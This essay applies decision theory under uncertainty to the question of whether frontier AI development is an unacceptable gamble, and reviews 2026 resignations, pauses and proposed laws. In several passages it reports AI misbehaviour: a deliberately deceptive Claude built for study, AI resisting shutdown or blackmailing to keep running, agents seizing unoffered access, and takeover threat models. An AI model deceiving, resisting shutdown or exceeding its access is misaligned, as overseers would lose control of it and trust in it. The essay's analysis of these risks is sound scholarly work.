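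Official precautionary principles are usually looser than maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two of them. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because they lack full scientific certainty, but they may still consider cost. The 1998 Wingspread statement goes further and calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have found the principle behind such cases, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better.

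In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends precautions against catastrophes in particular. One of his reasons is the difference between known and unknown odds. The other two are that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Someone who always maximises expected value could accept the last two, since they concern mistakes in applying that rule. In 2024 he concluded that strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if it would be unwise to wait for more information. He also urged regulators to consider the best outcomes, which could be "miracles". His principle therefore allows the government in the example to wait, but doesn't require it to.

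### Judging by the worst plausible probability

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who have a range of probabilities but can't settle on one. People using the rule calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and judge it by the lowest result. Proceeding is worth 99 if the risk is 1% and 75 if it is 25%, so it counts as 75 and the government waits. The government would proceed only if the top of the range were below 10%.

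Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses more of the evidence than maximin does, but the decision still depends on the highest estimate considered plausible. The government will wait if its advisers treat Tegmark's 90% as plausible, even if every other estimate is tiny, and will proceed if they dismiss everything above 5%. The rule can't determine which estimates are plausible, and much of the dispute about AI is over that question.

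Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, calls this attitude ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding as if uncertain probabilities were unfavourable. She contrasts it with risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are known. The difference would matter if research established that the risk was exactly 7%. The range would then shrink to a single number, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would let the government proceed, because 93 is more than 90. A risk-avoidant government might still wait. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution.

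### Giving the worse outcome extra weight

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, explains how to calculate with risk-avoidance. An option with two possible outcomes guarantees at least the worse one and offers some chance, p, of the better one. Its risk-weighted expected utility is:

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here u is the utility of an outcome, and r is a function that describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chance of something better counts for less than its probability. At a 7% risk of extinction, p is 0.93 and proceeding is worth:

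0 + 0.93² × (100 − 0) ≈ 86.5

That is less than 90, so the government waits. The 7% chance of extinction gets a weight of 13.5%, almost twice its probability. The break-even risk falls from 10% to about 5.1%:

(1 − q)² × 100 = 90, so q = 1 − √0.9 ≈ 0.051

The scores already reflect how bad extinction is, so a defender of expected utility could object that this rule counts its badness twice. Buchak thinks probabilities and scores leave out how a person balances making the bad cases less bad against making the good cases better. Reasonable people balance them differently, and the difference matters most in a choice they can't repeat, such as whether to risk human extinction. Someone might prefer a certain $4 to one coin flip for $10 or nothing, but almost anyone would choose the flips if they could repeat the choice a thousand times, because they would average close to $5 a flip.

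Buchak also argues that people who choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs his passengers' permission to drive them without fixing the belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. She tentatively suggests that the most cautious reasonable attitude gives the worse half of the outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to that and would lower the break-even risk in the earlier example to about 4%. Maximin is more cautious than this limit allows because it ignores the good outcomes altogether.

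Buchak's argument concerns climate change and future people, but AI developers also expose people to risk without knowing their attitudes toward it. The seatbelt comparison, in which caution takes only a few minutes, works less well if AI could cure serious diseases, because patients may die during the delay. Buchak says she can't explain why people may complain that a choice was too risky but not that it was too cautious.

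| Rule | Value of proceeding, compared with 90 for waiting | Verdict | When the government may proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the best outcome | 100 | Proceed | Whenever success is better than waiting |
| Expected value at the best guess | 93 | Proceed | The risk is below 10% |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 86.5 | Wait | The risk is below 5.1% |
| Worst plausible probability | 75 | Wait | The top of the range is below 10% |
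| Maximin | 0 | Wait | Never, while waiting is safe |

Except under maximin, the choice of rule often matters less than the value placed on success. If only the life expectancy of people alive today counts, Bostrom's figures give a break-even risk of 97%, and squaring p lowers it only to 83%. If a year of a future person's life counts for a hundredth as much as a year of a present person's, the break-even risk is 0.16%, and squaring p lowers it to 0.08%. Differences in values can therefore change the tolerable risk by a factor of 1,000 under the same cautious rule, while disagreement over Buchak's formula usually changes it by no more than a factor of about two.

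### When waiting could also end in catastrophe

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that any precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe. For example, a government that delays AI might leave people without the medicine they need to survive a pandemic. If a possible catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, it rules out waiting as well as proceeding.

Manson's objection defeats maximin because, once waiting has any chance of ending in extinction, the worst outcome of both options is 0 and the rule can't be used to choose between them. A common tie-breaker is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are 100 for proceeding and 90 for waiting. The government would now proceed, even if it had learned only that waiting carries a one in a trillion risk of extinction. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic excludes such far-fetched dangers, but not pandemics or nuclear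 war.

The rules that use probabilities still work, because they compare how likely catastrophe is under each option. Suppose waiting carries a 1% risk of extinction that proceeding would remove. The expected value of waiting falls to 89.1, and the break-even risk of proceeding rises from 10% to 10.9%. With r(p) = p², the break-even risk rises from 5.1% to 6.1%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the government should proceed only if the plausible risk of waiting reached about 17%. A threat that is equally likely either way, such as an asteroid, doesn't change the break-even risk, because it reduces both values in the same proportion.

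Buchak's climate example also has a possible disaster on both sides. She supposes that unrestricted industry carries a 5% chance of extreme warming, which has a utility of −10,000 for future people, and a 95% chance of a good outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions lowers the chance of disaster to 1%, but the good outcome is then worth 0. Expected utility favours unrestricted industry, by −25 to −100. With r(p) = p², the values are:

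Unrestricted industry: −10,000 + 0.95² × 10,500 ≈ −524

Limited emissions: −10,000 + 0.99² × 10,000 = −199

Future people with this attitude to risk would want the limits, even though the limits don't rule out disaster.

Critics of an AI pause who name a catastrophe that might follow from it therefore also have to argue that the danger is large enough, and that AI would reduce it by enough, to offset the risk of proceeding. Aaronson's case for accepting a 2% risk has this form. Supporters of a pause have to make the same comparison and count the risk that development moves to less careful countries.

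### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected-value calculations can fail if there is no limit to how bad the outcome could be. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in 2009 with his "dismal theorem", which he applied to climate change. His argument has three steps.

1. Losing consumption hurts more the poorer people already are. At a curvature above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With the formula used earlier for a curvature of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, cutting consumption to a tenth of today's level costs 9 units of utility, cutting it to a hundredth costs 99, and cutting it to a thousandth costs 999.

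2. Nobody knows exactly how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and people have to estimate this from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than an ordinary bell curve would suggest. Statisticians call this a fat tail.

3. If the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected loss is infinite.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of consumption falling to a tenth is 1 in 1,000, and that each further tenfold fall is half as likely as the one before. The expected loss is then:

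(0.001 × 9) + (0.0005 × 99) + (0.00025 × 999) + … ≈ 0.009 + 0.05 + 0.25 + …

Each term is about five times the one before, so the sum has no limit. If each further fall were instead 20 times less likely, each term would be about half the one before, and the sum would be finite. Weitzman's own result was that, under his assumptions, there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today to guarantee themselves a little extra consumption in the future.

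William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities shrink slowly enough and utility falls without limit. A society that accepted the second condition would give up almost all its income to remove a minute chance of total ruin, and no society treats asteroids that way. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens. This argument is good for a climate that warms over decades, but weaker for an AI catastrophe that might be sudden.

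Putting a floor under utility makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman accepted this, but noted that the answer then depends heavily on where the floor is. In Jones's model, death has a utility of 0, so extinction is a finite loss of 6 units for today's people. The theorem therefore doesn't show that extinction is infinitely bad or that any risk of it is intolerable. It also wouldn't help anyone choose between proceeding and waiting if both had an infinite expected loss. The useful part of Weitzman's argument is that the most extreme outcomes, which people have the least data on, can dominate the result.

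### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In Bostrom's version of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a minute chance that he is honest gives handing over the wallet a positive expected value.

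Abandoning expected value doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a roughly 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting anything, and will almost certainly die that night.

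Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. A timid theory sometimes permits refusing a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however large that prize is. A theory that avoids both must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper compares timidity to running out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops.

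Buchak's formula is reckless too, unless utility has an upper limit. With r(p) = p², a one in a billion chance has a weight of only one in 10^18, but a large enough prize still makes up for that. An upper limit also has strange consequences. If enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies to bring the universe close to the limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would have almost no value.

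Some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a threshold, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Beckstead and Thomas call the usual version "fatally flawed" because the result depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless ways, each with a probability below the threshold. They describe a better version, in which people rank the outcomes from worst to best and give the extreme ends only enough weight to break ties. This version avoids the flaw, but they think it is still implausibly timid.

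A threshold would also create a loophole for AI developers. Suppose people ignored any risk below two in a million. A company could then make 10,000 releases, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and treat every one as safe, even though the total risk would be about 1%. Anyone who uses a threshold should apply it to the whole programme of releases.

If a technology's risk of killing everyone really is one in a billion, the case against it has a serious problem, because the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people alive today is only eight. The case for stopping would then depend mainly on future people, and with 10^16 of them the expected loss rises to 10 million lives. Some of Bostrom's estimates of the future population are so large that even a risk of one in 10^30 would mean trillions of expected deaths, and Häggström considers it completely impractical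 to take such calculations literally.

Pascal's mugging is not much of a problem if the risk of extinction is several per cent. At 5%, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, not counting future generations. Nobody would dismiss a 5% chance of a plane crash as too small to consider. Someone can reject Pascal's mugging, put an upper limit on value and ignore every probability below one in a million, and still refuse a 5% risk of extinction.

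A critic of AI therefore can't apply the 5% from a survey about the whole future of AI to the release of one chatbot, whose risk may be far smaller. Developers also can't dismiss a risk as Pascalian just because a report estimates it at one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues showed, the chance that the report is wrong may make the overall risk a thousand times larger. Tiny probabilities can also be a problem in arguments for AI, if someone justifies a present danger with a minute chance that AI will create an enormous number of happy lives.

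A risk can also be large even if one person can barely change it. A government that could lower the risk from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives in expectation, and it wouldn't face Pascal's problem of acting on a tiny probability. An engineer whose resignation would lower the risk by one in a billion would save eight lives in expectation, but she would face that problem.

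## The arguments over whether frontier AI is an unacceptable gamble

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned over the risk. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the post had 169 million views by 13 September.

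### What Coxon alleged

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak to withstand competitive pressure, rather than fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to continue. Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* quotes him calling Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble". He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

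He had little to gain from saying so. He says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned some OpenAI shares. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would have to later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His testimony is therefore about incentives and what his colleagues believe.

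Several colleagues confirmed what Coxon said about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". These replies show that people building AI sincerely fear it, but not that their fear is justified, since people in the same industry can sincerely share a mistaken belief.

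### The case against the companies

Häggström sets out the first three premises below. The others come from his discussion of what the companies owe the rest of humanity and from what Hubinger and others say about the state of safety research.

1. It is possible to build an AI that is far better than people at everything relevant to taking over the world.
2. Companies may succeed in doing so fairly soon.
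3. Unless developers make sure that such an AI has the goals people want it to have, it may pursue other goals at people's expense.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make sure of this.
5. Continuing to build more capable AI therefore carries a serious risk of killing everyone or permanently taking control from them.
6. It is wrong to impose a risk of that size on people who have not agreed to it.

If all six are true, the companies should stop until they can show that the risk is small.

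Häggström argues that such an AI is possible because evolution is unlikely to have made humans as intelligent as anything can be, and because thinking is a way of processing information, which doesn't require a brain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), compares people's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species that has nothing against them. Geoffrey Hinton similarly says it is hard to think of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one, apart from a baby controlling its mother.

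A common reply is that an AI without a body can only produce text. Häggström answers that developers already give AI agents access to the internet, and that an AI could persuade or hire people to act for it.

The claim about goals doesn't require the AI to be hostile. Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Almost any goal gives an AI similar reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't choose which goals an AI ends up with, since they grow it through training. They note that people evolved a taste for energy-rich food but went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so they think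 the word "gamble" understates the danger by implying some chance of winning.

Häggström needs much less certainty for his argument than they do for theirs, because he only has to show that the risk is too large to impose. He thinks developers must prove otherwise before they deploy a model. He quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that "further research is needed" to describe such risks fully. Häggström finds this uncomfortably similar to the last sentence of the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere. The comparison of the wording is fair, but GPT-4 was much weaker than the system his premises describe.

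### Whether anyone agreed to the risk

If AI developers needed informed consent, as surgeons do, they would have to ask everyone on Earth. In a 2006 paper that Häggström discusses, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson identified a dilemma in extending informed consent to everyone a project affects. Giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, but a procedure without vetoes isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

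A little arithmetic shows how quickly vetoes would stop a project. Suppose only one person in a billion would refuse. Among eight billion people, the chance that nobody refuses is:

(1 − 0.000000001)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0003

Under a rule that strict, a project with almost unanimous support would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of going ahead. Such a rule would also have prevented most roads, dams and power stations.

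In other work, Hansson suggests a more practical standard. He starts from a person's right not to have others put them at risk, and allows exceptions if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can qualify because, although drivers endanger one another, they can all drive and are all bound by the same traffic laws. Building superintelligence is harder to defend by this standard. A farmer in Kenya might benefit if AI discovered a cure for malaria, so the system could work to her advantage if the odds were good enough. But a few companies are choosing the risk for her, and she has no influence over the rules they follow.

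Häggström thinks the alternative to individual consent is collective consent through democracy. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue, and voters who understood it. He sees neither at present. He adds that people deserve a say even if there is no catastrophe, because success would probably disrupt every part of the labour market.

Opinion polls give some idea of how such a vote might go. Häggström cites press reports of two polls as evidence that a silent majority in the West favours slowing down. In a 2023 American poll, 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, and in a 2025 British poll, 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. Groups that campaign for stricter AI rules commissioned both polls, and most respondents had probably spent little time on the question. The results still count against the claim that the public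 has accepted the risk. Using a chatbot also doesn't amount to agreeing that its maker may build something far more powerful.

A democratic vote can make a decision legitimate, but it also falls short of getting each person's consent. Americans make up about 4% of the people whom an American company's superintelligence could kill, so a national vote would leave out most of those at risk. Even a worldwide majority vote would expose the minority who voted no.

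People who are seriously ill might object that nobody asked for their consent to a delay either. By ordinary moral standards, this complaint matters less, because failing to rescue someone usually seems less wrong than endangering them. Buchak admits that she can't explain the difference. The consent objection fails if the risk is negligible.

### The catastrophe may be too implausible to count

Yann LeCun rejects the premises about capability and goals. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the planning ability that human-level intelligence requires. He also thinks the desire to dominate comes from human evolution rather than intelligence itself, and that engineers will make AI safe by improving its design, as they did with jet engines.

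Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that businesses adopt AI slowly and won't give a system important powers until it has proved reliable in less important work, so they expect that an AI that followed its instructions in a disastrously literal way would fail early, and its owner would fix it or stop using it.

If either argument is right, it completely defeats the charge of gambling with everyone's life, which the other defences do not. But both have weak points. Russell's coffee example shows that an AI doesn't need a desire to dominate to resist being switched off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had offered them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security would have stopped them, which is probably true of those agents.

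Some evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that describes the study, objects that real work is rarely so well specified and that some of the models released in this period were worse to use. These objections are a reason not to extrapolate from the finding to superintelligence, but they don't support confidence that progress will stall.

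The critics' best reply is the one that Ord and colleagues made to the collider reviews: being probably right isn't enough to make the risk tiny. Suppose someone is 95% sure that LeCun is correct, in which case there is no danger, and thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if he is wrong:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

That person agrees with LeCun almost completely and still faces a 1% risk of extinction. The weakness of the reply is the 20%, which is the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Someone who thinks many other obstacles to catastrophe would remain even if LeCun's argument is faulty would choose a far smaller figure.

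### Learning by building and releasing

Anthropic was founded on the idea that people can't make advanced AI safe without advanced AI to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a 2023 experiment in which Hubinger's team at Anthropic set out to build a version of the company's model, Claude, that deceived its users. The model would seem to help people while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception, which they could not have learned from a model too simple to deceive anyone.

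Amodei (2026) uses the same reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to explain why he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

People also learn about a model by releasing it. Häggström notes that users kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after release. He rightly treats this as a failure of testing, but a defender of gradual release can argue that if laboratory tests always miss something, it is better to find out what while the models are still too weak to do much harm.

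This defence supports building some models, but it was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei himself calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and says that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers already have more to study than they can get through, they don't need a more powerful model yet. Amodei concludes that companies should slow down, but a critic can use his premises to argue for stopping at the current level until researchers catch up.

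Studying a dangerous model can also put the people who study it at risk. Häggström gives the example of a model that is extremely good at manipulating people. The developer would need to rule out this ability before letting staff talk to the model, but staff have to talk to it to find out. Developers can reduce the problem by limiting what testers can do on the model's behalf and by having other people check the testers' decisions, but they can't eliminate it, and it gets worse as models improve.

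Finally, the need to study models is no reason to build them as fast as one's competitors do.

### If one company stops, others will go on

Competition is the usual explanation for the speed of AI development. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Amodei counts authoritarian governments as well as other companies among the competitors.

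A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts rough numbers on this reasoning. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

The comparison leaves out two things: whether Anthropic would win, and what its presence does to the race. Let p be the chance that the careful company gets there first if it takes part, and let s be the amount by which one more competitor lowers everyone's chance of success, because they all have to hurry. If the company takes part, the chance that things go well is:

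p × (0.80 − s) + (1 − p) × (0.60 − s) = 0.60 + 0.20p − s

If a company stays out, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.60. Taking part improves that chance only if 0.20p is greater than s, where p is the company's chance of winning and s is the amount by which the extra competition lowers the chance of avoiding disaster. For a company with a one in three chance of winning, the gain is at most 6.7 percentage points, and it disappears if the extra competition lowers the chance by at least that much. Even if the extra competition adds no risk, the chance of disaster is still one in three.

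Nobody has measured s, but Häggström's history of the industry suggests it could be substantial. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI started their companies because they distrusted OpenAI. All of these founders thought they would be the responsible ones, but every company they started added a competitor.

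Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But he thinks a responsible company can make its rivals safer through a "Race to the Top". When people take a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, which supports him. If this effect is large enough, s is negative and taking part helps everyone. thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to hurry as well as to copy its safety practices, and that this is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

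The race defence can excuse a company for not stopping alone, but not the race itself, because a government could stop all the companies in its territory together, and several governments could agree to do so. Häggström compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He says the companies' reasoning explains their behaviour without excusing it.

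Amodei thinks that a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Häggström answers that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, proposes a way to test whether China would slow down. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

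If this plan fails, China could use the pause to catch up. But the plan would produce evidence about a question that both sides now answer mostly by guessing. Besides competition with China, Amodei's objections to a pause include AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely, so he might oppose a pause even if every country joined it. thezvi would like him to say plainly whether he would.

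### Amodei's argument that developers can make the risk small

In his November essay Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risks depends on choices, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Safeguards affect whether criminals can use a model to make a weapon. Careful training, good tools for looking inside a model and a willingness to hold it back affect whether people lose control of it.

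He is right that the risk isn't fixed. The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 contained the same programming error, but only the Therac-25 killed people. This is also a good objection to treating a survey's estimate of 5% or 10% as a property of the technology.

But showing that choices affect a risk doesn't show that anyone knows which choices would make it small. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without argument, and calls the view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Excellent operations can fix the kind of problem that caused the incidents of 2026, such as a misconfigured test environment. It is less clear that they can solve a problem nobody knows how to solve, and Hubinger says that aligning superintelligence is still such a problem.

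Lifland disagrees about how long the solution will take. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, the lead over China is much too short and the plan can't work without an international agreement. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so neither he nor Amodei can support his view with a previous case.

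One company's good choices also do little about the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

If one of them cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 14%. Amodei knows this, which is one reason he wants a law. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

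### What the companies have done so far

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* reports that the signatories said industry, government and society might need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, and warned of the competitive pressure on companies. They asked for the ability to slow down but didn't commit anyone to doing so.

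Amodei went further in his September essay, published four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had started to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

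The November essay turns this into five principles for an American law: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and controls on how fast the frontier advances. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next.

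Anthropic has also acted alone. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. The company will try a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exemption for safety research, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

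Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI was taking over its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay of pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

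These are middle values from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. It also measures only part of the delay's value, because Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment work. If that work prevents a theft of the model's weights, the delay could be valuable even if AI progress slows by only a weekend.

OpenAI had paused some of its work after its own incidents. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, it published a statement saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches points out that the statement sets no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

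### The share prospectus

On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, which contains some of its frankest statements about risk. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. The company warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it also said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep running.

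A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the danger is. Companies have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, since investors can sue over a danger they weren't told about. In the same article, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, makes the better criticism that Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology's abilities could outpace its safety.

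thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing actually plays the danger down. He finds only brief mentions of existential risk. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Amodei calls the full version of that process, with no people involved, dangerous for any company to attempt. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic stops short of the full version. But investors are paying it to get close, and the company currently decides for itself where to stop.

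### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches asks how outsiders could know that Anthropic delayed training. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. A LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had finished training one set of models and was using its computers for a later stage, as it would have done anyway.

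There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic mentioned it in the prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Another commenter thought an employee would expose an outright fake. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, but it is unclear how much, or whether the company gave up anything it wanted. Anthropic still released its new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

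The 14-day wait is harder to check because it depends on distinguishing safety research from capability research. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, so it could ask them to record the planned date of each training run, inspect the list of jobs that used a new model, and publish what they found. But thezvi points out that evaluators still don't have all the access the companies promised.

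The delay could still have value, but the plan depends on rivals slowing down in response, and a rival that distrusts Anthropic has no reason to do so.

### Whether legal limits would protect the biggest companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's proposed law on the day it appeared. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulating companies with many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei wants to give officials the power to turn AI off but says nothing about making sure they behave well.

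The complaint about newcomers is partly right, because tests and evaluators cost a small company about as much as a large one. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million, that would be about 0.06% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale, but 10% of the funds of a start-up with $500 million. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms but not one trying to catch up.

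The waiting period, by contrast, would deprive a company with the best model of its most valuable research tool for two or three months, while a company further behind would lose less. Incumbents who wanted a law only to protect themselves would have little reason to ask for this.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better grounds for suspicion. According to Tech Trenches, in October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Outsiders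 will learn more about Anthropic's position from the next bill it supports than from the draft or the essay.

Amodei wants a defined legal process to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputes over blocked models anyway, because the science of risk assessment is so poor, but prefers a government's judgement to a company's assessment of its own product. Regulators can fail, as Fukushima's did, but leaving the decision to the operator didn't help there either.

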